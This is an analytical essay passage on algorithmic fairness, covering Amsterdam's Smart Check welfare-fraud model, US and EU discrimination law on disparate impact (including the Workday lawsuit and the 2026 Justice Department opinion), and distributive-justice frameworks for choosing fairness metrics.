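Amsterdam's experience is close to a fair test of the critique, because the city tried hard to build a fair algorithm for deciding which welfare applications needed investigation. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of childcare benefits fraud, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021.

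Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible, since anyone who gets too much in benefits has to pay it back. MIT Technology Review's account, available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), describes Smart Check, a model trained on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier claims, and left out age, gender and nationality. Investigators could demand bank statements and make unannounced home visits, and more than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong.

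The first version was biased all the same. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures.

| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

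The city chose to equalise the second row because it thought each group should bear the same burden of needless investigations. Of the measures taken as a share of everyone in a group, this one best fits the argument about harm to communities. Equalising it does not equalise the false positive rate in the last row, because the groups differ in how many applications deserved investigation. The figures imply that the share was about 60% for non-Dutch and 47% for Dutch applicants in these data. If the city had cut the non-Dutch figure in the second row to 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

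To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones, and it did the reverse for the other cases. For example, if 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases had deserved investigation, weights of 0.83 and 1.25 would make each group count as 50 such cases. The model then learns from data in which both groups deserved investigation at the same rate, roughly in line with Friedler and colleagues' "we're all equal" assumption. In tests, this nearly closed the gap, and in the summer of 2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications.

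| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost no difference | Men, about as before |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

The bias had returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Some of this may have been chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Smart Check also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, because over half of the training cases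 had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants. A higher threshold would have led to fewer investigations, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the correction, which reweighted by nationality, widened that gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned of a similar problem, writing that a model corrected for migrants in general might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

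The people the model would have scored had objected much earlier. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer variables but still wanted the project stopped. *Slimme Check* (Openresearch.amsterdam, 2024) later mentioned only the council's "valuable input". In March 2022, two months before the city tested the first model for bias, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Arithmetic supports the second objection. In every thousand applications, a model that caught 80% of fraud and wrongly flagged 5% of honest applicants would flag about 24 fraudulent applications and 49 honest ones. About two thirds of the people flagged would be honest, even if the mistakes were spread evenly across groups. The city was also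 looking for serious errors, which weakens the calculation somewhat.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been hard to justify continuing with a model that contained "enormous bias". The pilot's manager had wanted another year to improve it. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic.

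The council's main objection to Smart Check would have applied even with perfect parity, just as Narayanan's imaginary COMPAS would still be used to jail people for future crimes. Its members wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not claimed it.

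The council, de Zwart and some city councillors had objected to the project on broader grounds, but it was stopped because of a gap between groups. The bias tests also showed that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, which the city might never have measured otherwise. The city has since gone back to relying on those caseworkers, which Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, calls "a bit like no decision". It tested both processes by the same standard but required only the model to pass.

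### Has fairness work delayed deeper reform?

Narayanan notes that many scholars assert or imply that small technical improvements take the pressure off institutions to change. He acknowledges that this is "hard to test empirically" and cites no study that has tested it. His closest evidence is that hiring vendors won good publicity from bias audits while avoiding scrutiny of whether their products worked. This shows that the vendors benefited from the audits, but not that employers would have improved their hiring without them.

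Amsterdam's experience can support either side. The city spent years on a model while claimants' other complaints remained, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among caseworkers. Yet the project uncovered that bias. Showing that Smart Check delayed reform would require knowing what Amsterdam would have done without it, perhaps by comparing it with similar cities that never tried an algorithm. Elsewhere, findings of bias have helped to end systems. Rotterdam suspended its welfare fraud model after Lighthouse Reports found that it discriminated against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. Oregon dropped a tool for deciding which families social workers should investigate after critics publicised racial bias in a similar one. The claim about delay is plausible for hiring vendors, but it remains a hypothesis as a general rule.

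Narayanan also concedes some successes. Facebook changed how it targeted advertisements, Amazon abandoned a CV screener that was biased against women, and a British police force altered a risk tool that might have flagged too many people from poorer areas. None of this would have happened without public scrutiny, which Narayanan credits to the fairness movement. In each case the problem lay largely in the algorithm, and fixing it did not require settling a political argument.

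The other cases went less well, for three reasons. Sometimes the gap was only a symptom of an institution that was failing anyway, as in hiring. Sometimes people had no effective way to appeal, as in the childcare scandal, though a right of appeal might not win over the people affected. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, the prospect of one only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in welfare AI. And sometimes the dispute was political. In 2016, Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery by cost and efficiency, and the share of white residents covered was more than double the share of black residents. Researchers can define fair coverage in many ways, but the public should decide how much a shop ought to do to repair centuries of racial inequality.

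In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), Abebe, Barocas and other researchers were more hopeful. They accepted much of the criticism but argued that computing can help people who want fundamental change. It can measure a problem, make people state their aims precisely, show the limits of technology, and draw attention to an old problem by giving it a new form. Narayanan quotes the last point with approval. All four uses fit work on fairness criteria reasonably well. Amsterdam's tests measured caseworkers' bias, and choosing among the rows of the table forced its officials to say which burden they wanted to share equally. The impossibility proofs showed that no software could satisfy everyone, and ProPublica made unequal treatment in criminal justice newsworthy again. None of these uses requires anyone to believe that a model that meets a criterion is fair.

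### Designing the whole bureaucracy

Narayanan proposes studying "algorithmic bureaucracies", public or private organisations in which people and software share decision-making. Someone in a bureaucracy has to choose its goals, turn them into policies and apply the policies to individuals. Fairness research has mostly examined the policies that machine-learning models supply.

Goals are hard to specify because officials rarely state them in advance. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that people discover how much they value, say, freedom over security only by choosing between actual policies. But somebody has to give an algorithm its goal at the start, and that may end up being an engineer who picks whatever is easiest to compute. Narayanan believes this is partly how algorithms for allocating donated organs came, with little public debate, to favour saving the most years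 of life over other ideas of who deserves a transplant.

Research can inform some of these choices. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. The threshold r ≥ c/b from the earlier bail example shows why. If a month in jail is as bad as being robbed, then c equals b, and a court could justify jailing someone for a month to prevent one robbery only if it were certain that the person would otherwise commit it. Quantitative research can therefore lead to conclusions far more radical than equalising two error rates.

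Budgets raise a similar question. Suppose an office can fund 100 places on a support scheme, and half of all applicants are in serious need. A lottery would give about 50 places to people in serious need. If building a model costs as much as 20 places, it would do better than the lottery only if more than 50 of the remaining 80 places (62.5%) went to people in serious need. The office might also want to know who would benefit most from a place, and they may not be the people most at risk. For example, a student about to leave college to run a well-funded company is likely to drop out, but needs counselling less than one who is failing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for this kind of problem.

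Better predictions may still matter a great deal. Narayanan quotes a 2018 simulation in which an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime, while also reducing racial disparities. Real judges might not have followed its advice, but even a fraction of that improvement would keep many people out of jail, so the model deserves attention as well as the institution.

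People also have to apply each policy to cases that nobody foresaw. In one study, 10% of judges made better predictions than the algorithm when they overruled it, apparently because they had information that it lacked. Judges also overrule scores for moral reasons, such as a defendant's youth. Narayanan imagines software that could explain its decisions, handle simple appeals and pass unusual cases to a person, but thought in 2025 that such software was not close. The essay recommends using predictive tools only to advise people until then.

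Amnesty International wants to ban governments from using risk-profiling algorithms, and wants public bodies to stop using them in the meantime (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026). A ban would prevent another Smart Check, but it would not address bias among caseworkers, and depending on its wording, it might also cover tools meant to help people.

One such tool shows why good intentions are not enough either. Since 2022, the Dutch benefits agency has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so it can offer them a personal adviser. By June 2024, more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, and the agency had found most of them through the algorithm. But auditors warned in 2025 that the agency might use what parents told their advisers for fraud enforcement, because staff who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes. Dagblad010's *Dienst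 Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the agency still uses the algorithm and has not entered it in the public register. Even if the algorithm found parents of every background equally well, they would still have reason to be careful about what they told their advisers.

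## What problem does discrimination law set?

Employers were testing job applicants long before machine learning, and American judges have spent more than fifty years deciding which of those tests are unlawful. Their rulings are a natural place to look for a statement of the problem, which fairness criteria lack. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and courts recognise two ways of breaking it. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as refusing to interview women. Under disparate impact, an employer can be liable, even without intent, for a neutral-looking rule that excludes many more people from one group than from another, unless the rule has a good enough business reason.

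### From Griggs to a three-step test

The Supreme Court introduced disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for many jobs, although neither had much to do with doing those jobs well. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. The lower courts found that the company had not meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court still ruled against Duke Power, holding that Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026).

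The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), describes how a case now proceeds if it reaches trial.

| Step | Who has to prove it | Nearest idea in machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A particular practice causes a disparity | The applicant | Statistical parity |
| The practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity | The employer | Validity of the target and the predictions |
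| The employer refuses an equally effective practice with less disparity | The applicant | Comparing models of similar accuracy |

The word "particular" in the first step means that workers must show which hiring practice caused an imbalance. In 1989, the Supreme Court considered an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other workers were white. It held that this imbalance was not enough without such a showing. Congress changed other parts of that ruling in 1991 but kept this requirement.

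None of the three steps is specifically about error-rate parity. Disparate-treatment law also prohibits some methods developers use to achieve it. When Congress banned race-norming in 1991, it also forbade employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests, so Hardt and colleagues' separate thresholds would probably be illegal in a hiring test.

### The four-fifths rule

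In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rule of thumb for the first step. An employer divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If the ratio is below four-fifths, or 0.8, the agencies generally treat it as evidence of an adverse impact.

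Suppose 80 men and 40 women take a warehouse company's test.

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Took the test | 80 | 40 |
| Passed | 40 | 14 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% |

The ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.70, which is below 0.8. If two more women had passed, it would have been exactly 0.8. With so few applicants, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, that would happen less than one time in a million. Under the Guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not count against a test if the numbers are small, and a ratio above 0.8 may count against it if the difference is statistically and practically significant.

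The ratio also depends on whether the employer counts passes or failures. If 98% of men and 94% of women pass a test, their pass rates are nearly equal, with a ratio of 0.96, but women fail three times as often as men.

A ratio of 0.70 at the warehouse could have several explanations. The test might measure whether people can lift the boxes they would handle every day, in which case the company has a good defence at the second step. It might be a vocabulary test that has nothing to do with the job, as in *Griggs*. Or a manager might have chosen the test to keep women out, which is disparate treatment. The law treats these cases differently, although the table is the same in all of them.

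Even if the test is useful, the company could lose at the third step. Suppose another test would pass 38 men and 16 women, identify good workers just as reliably and cost no more. The ratio would rise to 0.84. Refusing to switch would then be unlawful, because the company would be excluding women for no benefit.

A good ratio doesn't protect an employer from being sued either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of black candidates for promotion passed a written exam, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of the black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court still allowed black candidates who had failed the exam to sue, because Title VII protects individuals and promoting other black candidates did not help them. An auditor who checked statistical parity only in the final decisions would have missed the disparity in exam results.

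### New York City's bias audits

New York City turned the first step into a disclosure rule. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers to have software independently audited before using it if it plays a substantial part in hiring or promotion decisions. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability.

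Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software without violating it, though a lawyer might use the figure in a Title VII case. The audit also doesn't have to show that the software predicts anything about job performance. Narayanan criticised vendors' own audits for the same omission.

For software that produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. These shares may be very different from the shares that get interviews. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each group score above the median. The published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and they are 18 men and 2 women, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.11.

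Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. When student investigators checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, they found 18 reports and 13 notices. The rest did not necessarily break the law. Employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part to be covered, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the rule. Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

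### The attack on disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. In a passage the Justice Department has quoted, the order criticizes "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. Under the law, an employer can rebut any such presumption at the second step, so the criticism is persuasive only if that step is very hard to pass.

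The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, dropped its pending disparate impact cases, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026). Its chair, Andrea Lucas, then asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, whether the agency's long-standing approach was constitutional. On June 9, 2026, the office answered that the approach was unconstitutional.

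The Office of Legal Counsel mainly argues in its opinion that disparate impact liability pushes employers into disparate treatment. Its chief example is from New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. In 2009, the Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The office argues that almost every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who fear lawsuits are safest hiring by quota. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and in the office's view it also forbids the government to pressure private companies into doing so.

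The office proposed treating a disparity as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, a phrase it took from Justice Antonin Scalia, and tightening all three steps to fit that purpose. It did not conclude that disparate impact has to end.

- The applicant would need strong proof that the particular practice caused the disparity, from the first court filing onwards.
- The employer would need only a rational business reason. Courts would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are related to the job.
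- The applicant would have to prove that an alternative works equally well. If its cost or effectiveness was reasonably debatable, the employer would win.

Under these rules, the warehouse company could probably keep its first test by arguing that the second one might cost slightly more.

The office also rejected the Guidelines' system of validation studies, in which employers show that a test with an adverse impact predicts or represents performance on the job. It counted 34 "essential" items of documentation for one kind of study, which supports the executive order's complaint that the second step is too hard. But this step is also where employers have to show that a hiring tool works, and an employer who needs only a plausible reason for using the tool has much less incentive to find out whether it does.

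Recent Supreme Court decisions give the office some support. In a 2015 housing case, the Court warned that liability based on statistics alone would raise "serious constitutional questions". In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it read part of the Voting Rights Act as covering only results that strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

*Griggs* is harder to reconcile with the office's reading. The office points out that Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That history makes it hard to believe the lower courts' finding that the company had not intended to discriminate, but the Supreme Court accepted the finding and ruled against the company because of its requirements' effects. The office also lists high school graduation among the requirements that courts should presume to be job-related, although it is one of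 the two requirements the Court struck down in *Griggs*. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) argues that the opinion contradicts decades of court decisions and Title VII itself.

### Why the lawsuits continue

Lawyers disagree about which agencies the opinion binds. Epstein Becker Green says only the EEOC, while the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says all federal agencies. The OPM, which manages the federal civil service, acted on the opinion on July 31, 2026, by removing references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind its own interpretive parts of the Guidelines, and the National Law Review reported that the government had scheduled the final rule for November 2026.

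Courts don't have to follow the opinion. *Disparate Impact Under Fire*, by the law firm Jackson Walker, explains that the opinion is legal advice to the executive branch, so it changes no statute and overrules no decision. Applicants can still sue under the 1991 text, and many states have their own laws. New York and New Jersey expanded theirs in December 2025, after the executive order. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), labor economists said that employers should keep collecting data on disparities, but that fewer new clients had been asking for broad audits in recent years.

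The opinion also does not cover age discrimination. According to a footnote, disparate impact claims about age don't raise the same difficulty, because courts applying the Constitution review age classifications less strictly than racial ones. This exception matters for the best-known American case about hiring software.

Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its software screened out applicants because of race, age and disability. Other applicants over 40 later joined the suit, saying that employers using Workday had rejected them for hundreds of jobs, nearly always without an interview. Workday sells the software but does not do the hiring, so the court first had to decide whether Title VII and similar laws covered it. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Judge Rita Lin decided Workday was not an employment agency,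 because it did not recruit candidates, but could plausibly be an agent of its customers if they had given it the job of rejecting and advancing applicants.

In May 2025, the judge let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the standard at this stage is lenient. On June 22, 2026, she let most of the newer claims proceed. One is that the software picks up signs of illness or disability, such as gaps in employment history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. On July 6, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier ruling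 that applicants can bring disparate impact claims about age.

These rulings decide who can be sued and for what, but not whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does, and says its technology looks only at qualifications and "not protected traits like race, age, or disability". That is a reasonable answer to a charge of disparate treatment, but a weak one to a charge of disparate impact, which concerns practices that look neutral.

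The applicants may find it hard to complete even the first step. An impact ratio is easy to calculate, but after three years they still don't have the data for it. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that they could not have the results of Workday's bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that the results were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests in order to give legal advice. The applicants also could not get from Workday the records of people who had applied to its customers, because the customers controlled those records. Some of those customers had told the applicants to ask Workday.

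### Preserving and transforming bias

European Union law has a similar pair of concepts. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination is applying a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. EU law has no four-fifths rule.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, argue that discrimination law is meant to do more than stop new discrimination. They contrast formal equality, which means treating people alike, with substantive equality, which means also changing practices so that disadvantaged groups have a real chance. They read EU law as aiming at substantive equality.

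Wachter and colleagues sort fairness criteria by how each one handles inequality already in the data. A bias-preserving criterion takes the recorded outcomes as its standard, so a model that reproduced them perfectly would always satisfy it. Error-rate parity and predictive parity are bias-preserving. Statistical parity is the main bias-transforming criterion. Even a perfect model can fail it, which Hardt and colleagues had considered a flaw but Wachter and colleagues see as its appeal.

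Suppose the warehouse company replaces its test with a model that predicts supervisors' ratings perfectly, and that 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants would get a good rating. The model meets every bias-preserving criterion, but its impact ratio is still 0.70. The supervisors may underrate women, or the shelves may be too high for most women, but a bias-preserving criterion gives the company no reason to check either possibility.

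So if a company chooses a bias-preserving criterion, its decisions may still leave one group at a disadvantage, which is enough to raise a prima facie case of indirect discrimination. The company then has to justify the disadvantage, and equal error rates do not justify it. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend bias-transforming criteria for decisions about people.

Their main example is the algorithm that set English school-leavers' grades in 2020, when the pandemic stopped the A-level exams that decide university places. It fitted each school's grades to the school's past results. A brilliant pupil at a school that had rarely produced top grades could be marked down because of earlier pupils' results, and this disproportionately affected poorer pupils and those from ethnic minorities. After a public outcry, the government used teachers' predictions instead. Wachter and colleagues point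 out that this corrected the algorithm but did nothing about why some schools had worse results.

The example only partly supports them. Marking down a brilliant pupil because of her school is an ordinary inaccuracy that a more accurate algorithm would have avoided. Normal exam results would also have shown the gap between good and bad schools, and it is less clear that an exam board should adjust grades to remove it. EU law also limits how far an employer can go in favouring an underrepresented group. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule in the German city of Bremen that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. A company that adopts statistical parity may therefore have to justify its methods as well.

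Even so, Wachter and colleagues' position differs sharply from the Office of Legal Counsel's. The Office's opinion would require the warehouse company to show little more than a plausible link between its perfect model's ratings and the job, and would treat an effort to equalise the selection rates as suspect. Wachter and colleagues would expect the company to justify the unequal rates.

### A wrong, or a sign of one?

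Part of this disagreement is about whether an unexplained disparity is wrong in itself. One reason to treat it only as evidence, as Fleisher treats the fairness criteria, is that a disparity can have many innocent causes. Men might apply to the warehouse only when they have experience, while women apply more widely. "Unexplained" may mean only that nobody has collected the data that would explain it. If the gap itself is the offence, an employer who can't find the cause can be sure of complying only by adjusting its hiring numbers. The people who lose jobs or promotions as a result, such as the New Haven firefighters, have done nothing wrong either.

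The argument for looking beyond motives is that people who are shut out lose the same job whatever the employer was thinking. *Griggs* involved black workers whom the state had sent to inferior segregated schools. A diploma requirement put them at a disadvantage again, and the company gained little from it because the diploma had little to do with the work. A law concerned only with motives has particular trouble with software, because a vendor and an employer can both mean well and still use a model that rejects qualified people from one group. Kalpana Kotagal, the only EEOC commissioner appointed by a Democrat, raised the biases of AI hiring tools when she objected to the agency's new priorities in 2026.

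Neither American position makes every disparity unlawful, because even the traditional version of Title VII lets the employer justify one. The two positions differ on how to treat an honest mistake. An employer might sincerely but wrongly believe that warehouse staff need a diploma, and so turn away far more black applicants than white ones. If a disparity matters only as a sign of hidden intent, a court that believed the employer seems to have little reason to rule against it. Under *Griggs*, the applicants would win because the unnecessary barrier is itself the wrong.

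That answer also has a difficulty. A white applicant without a diploma faces the same needless barrier and loses the same job, but has no claim if the rule mostly excludes black applicants. Someone who thinks the disparity adds to the wrong has to explain what it adds. Hellman and others have proposed the best candidates, such as compounding an earlier injustice or further lowering a group's standing in society.

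## How have later proposals restated the problem?

Lawyers have argued for fifty years about what an unexplained gap between groups adds to the wrong of losing a job. Since about 2020, several researchers have tried to answer that kind of question before choosing a measure. Some begin with philosophical theories about sharing benefits and burdens. Others begin with existing injustices, the causes of a gap, or the views of people who work with the system. Each proposal is meant to explain what fairness criteria leave unexplained, but it may give people something else to disagree about instead of identifying the problem.

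### Who benefits, and who has a claim?

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, treat every group criterion as a view about how to distribute a benefit. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, includes a later version of their framework. Anyone who uses it has to make four choices:

- how much each possible result helps or harms the person affected (the utility)
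- which groups to compare
- which people have an equal claim to the benefit (the claim differentiator)
- what a just distribution looks like (the pattern of justice)

The thesis illustrates these choices with a bank, using made-up utilities for the applicants.

| | Would repay | Would default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gets a loan | +10 | −5 |
| Does not get a loan | −1 | 0 |

A refusal costs a reliable applicant only 1, because another bank will probably lend to them. If only people who would repay have a claim, a group's average benefit depends on its true positive rate (TPR), the share of those people who get a loan:

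10 × TPR − 1 × (1 − TPR) = 11 × TPR − 1

Someone who adopts equal opportunity as the criterion for fair lending assumes that a loan is worth the same to men and women, that people who would default have no claim to one, and that justice means equality. Under these assumptions, men and women benefit equally exactly when their true positive rates are equal, which is what equal opportunity requires. Different assumptions about what the benefit is worth and who has a claim to it lead to other criteria.

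| Criterion | What counts as the benefit or harm | Who is compared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical parity | The positive decision | Everyone |
| Equal opportunity | The positive decision | People with the outcome |
| Equal false positive rates | The positive decision | People without the outcome |
| Predictive parity | The outcome | People with a positive decision |
| Calibration by group | The outcome | People with the same score |

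Predictive parity looks strange in this table because the bank's own decision determines who has a claim. It makes more sense as a test of what we can infer about people from a decision than as a principle for sharing out loans.

All five criteria use equality as their pattern of justice. Baumann and colleagues add three other patterns from philosophy. Maximin means making the worst-off group as well off as possible. Prioritarianism means adding up everyone's benefits but giving extra weight to the worst-off group. Sufficientarianism means bringing every group up to some minimum.

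The pattern can change which policy a bank should choose. Suppose a bank earns 1 from each repaid loan, loses 3 on each default and needs a total profit of at least 60. It has 100 male applicants, all certain to repay. It has 160 female applicants, of whom 40 are certain to repay and 120 have a 50% chance of repaying, so 100 of the women would repay. A loan to one of those 120 women loses the bank 1 on average.

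| Policy | Reliable men who get a loan | Reliable women who get a loan | Men's average benefit | Women's average benefit | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest profit | 100% | 40% | 10 | 3.4 | 140 |
| Highest equal rates | 60% | 60% | 5.6 | 5.6 | 60 |
| Maximin | 100% | 80% | 10 | 7.8 | 60 |

A "reliable" applicant here is one who would repay. Under maximin, the bank uses its profits on loans to men to cover 80 loans to riskier women. To equalise the rates, it has to turn away 40 men who would have repaid, and then it can afford only 40 of the loans to riskier women. Equality therefore leaves both groups worse off, which is a case of levelling down. A prioritarian would agree with the maximin policy, and a sufficientarian who set the minimum at 5 would accept either of the last two.

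However, these results leave out the 40 women who default under the maximin policy. Suppose that every applicant has a claim, and that a default does 15 units of harm instead of 5. The women's average benefit is then 2.1 under the highest-profit policy, 1.6 under equal rates and 1.1 under the policy that was best for them before. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off group should now choose the highest-profit policy, even though the bank and its applicants are the same and only the judgements about who has a claim and how much harm a default does have changed.

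Baumann also tried the framework on a set of German credit records, with imagined representatives of the borrowers choosing maximin. Most of the best available compromises between the bank's profit and the borrowers' benefit would have lost the bank money. The assumed values help to explain why. A person with a repayment chance of p gains from a loan on average if

10p − 5(1 − p) > −p

which is true whenever p is above 31%. A bank that charges 10% interest and loses the whole loan on a default needs p to be above 91%. The thesis offers "no principled solution" for choosing a point between the two.

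Baumann and colleagues acknowledge two other limits of their framework. It compares averages, which can hide large differences within a group, and it leaves out theories such as Robert Nozick's, on which a distribution is just if people acquired what they have fairly, whatever the pattern. They also accept that utilities are hard to define in practice. The framework is best understood as a way to state a problem. Two people can use it to see that they disagree about the harm of a default, but it doesn't determine how harmful a default is.

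### Starting from Rawls

In 2023, Stefan Buijsman, a philosopher of technology, tried to specify the problem further by adopting John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls held that social and economic inequalities are just only if they attach to positions open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity and give the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) explain how Buijsman used these conditions to choose a metric for each kind of decision.

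A bank applying the method looks for the result that does the most damage to the worst-off group. Buijsman concluded from simulations, including those by Liu and colleagues, that defaults do far more damage than refusals, and therefore recommended equal false positive rates. In medical diagnosis, a missed disease may be the worst result, so false negatives matter more. In hiring, fair equality of opportunity takes priority over benefit to the worst-off, so an employer should use a causal metric to check that an applicant's social background has no effect on their chances.

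The argument about loans is weakest in its last step, the claim that equal false positive rates would help the worst-off group. Liu and colleagues compared statistical parity with equal opportunity, so their simulations are better evidence that defaults are costly than they are for this claim. A bank that lent to nobody would have equal false positive rates but do nothing for the worst-off group. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp think that equalising the rates will very probably help that group if the bank also aims for accuracy. If equalising them doesn't help, they would have the bank maximise the group's financial position directly, which is much closer to what Rawls wrote.

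People who apply Rawls's theory to lending can still disagree about which applicants it protects. The representatives in Baumann's example chose maximin, which Rawls made famous, and counted only applicants who would repay, whereas Buijsman's metric counts only applicants who would not.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp turn the method into a general procedure for justifying metrics when an organisation assesses the impact of an AI system. The assessor starts with a broad concept, such as fairness, and asks what purpose it serves. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that the main purpose of fairness is to guide how people treat each other, in a way that promotes harmony and trust. The assessor then picks the conception (a more specific interpretation, such as Rawls's) that best serves this purpose in the setting, and derives the metric from it.

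By this standard, Buijsman's own choice of Rawls needs a defence. The 2025 paper admits that Buijsman gave none and "merely appeals to the influence of Rawls on current debates". Yet most of the disagreement is about this choice. Someone who prefers Nozick's theory could accept everything Buijsman wrote about false positives and still reject the metric.

The procedure works better for insurance, which has a narrower purpose. The paper discusses an argument by Baumann and Michele Loi that insurance exists to spread costs, and that people can share costs in two ways. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of young drivers, whose claims average $900 a year, and older drivers, whose claims average $500.

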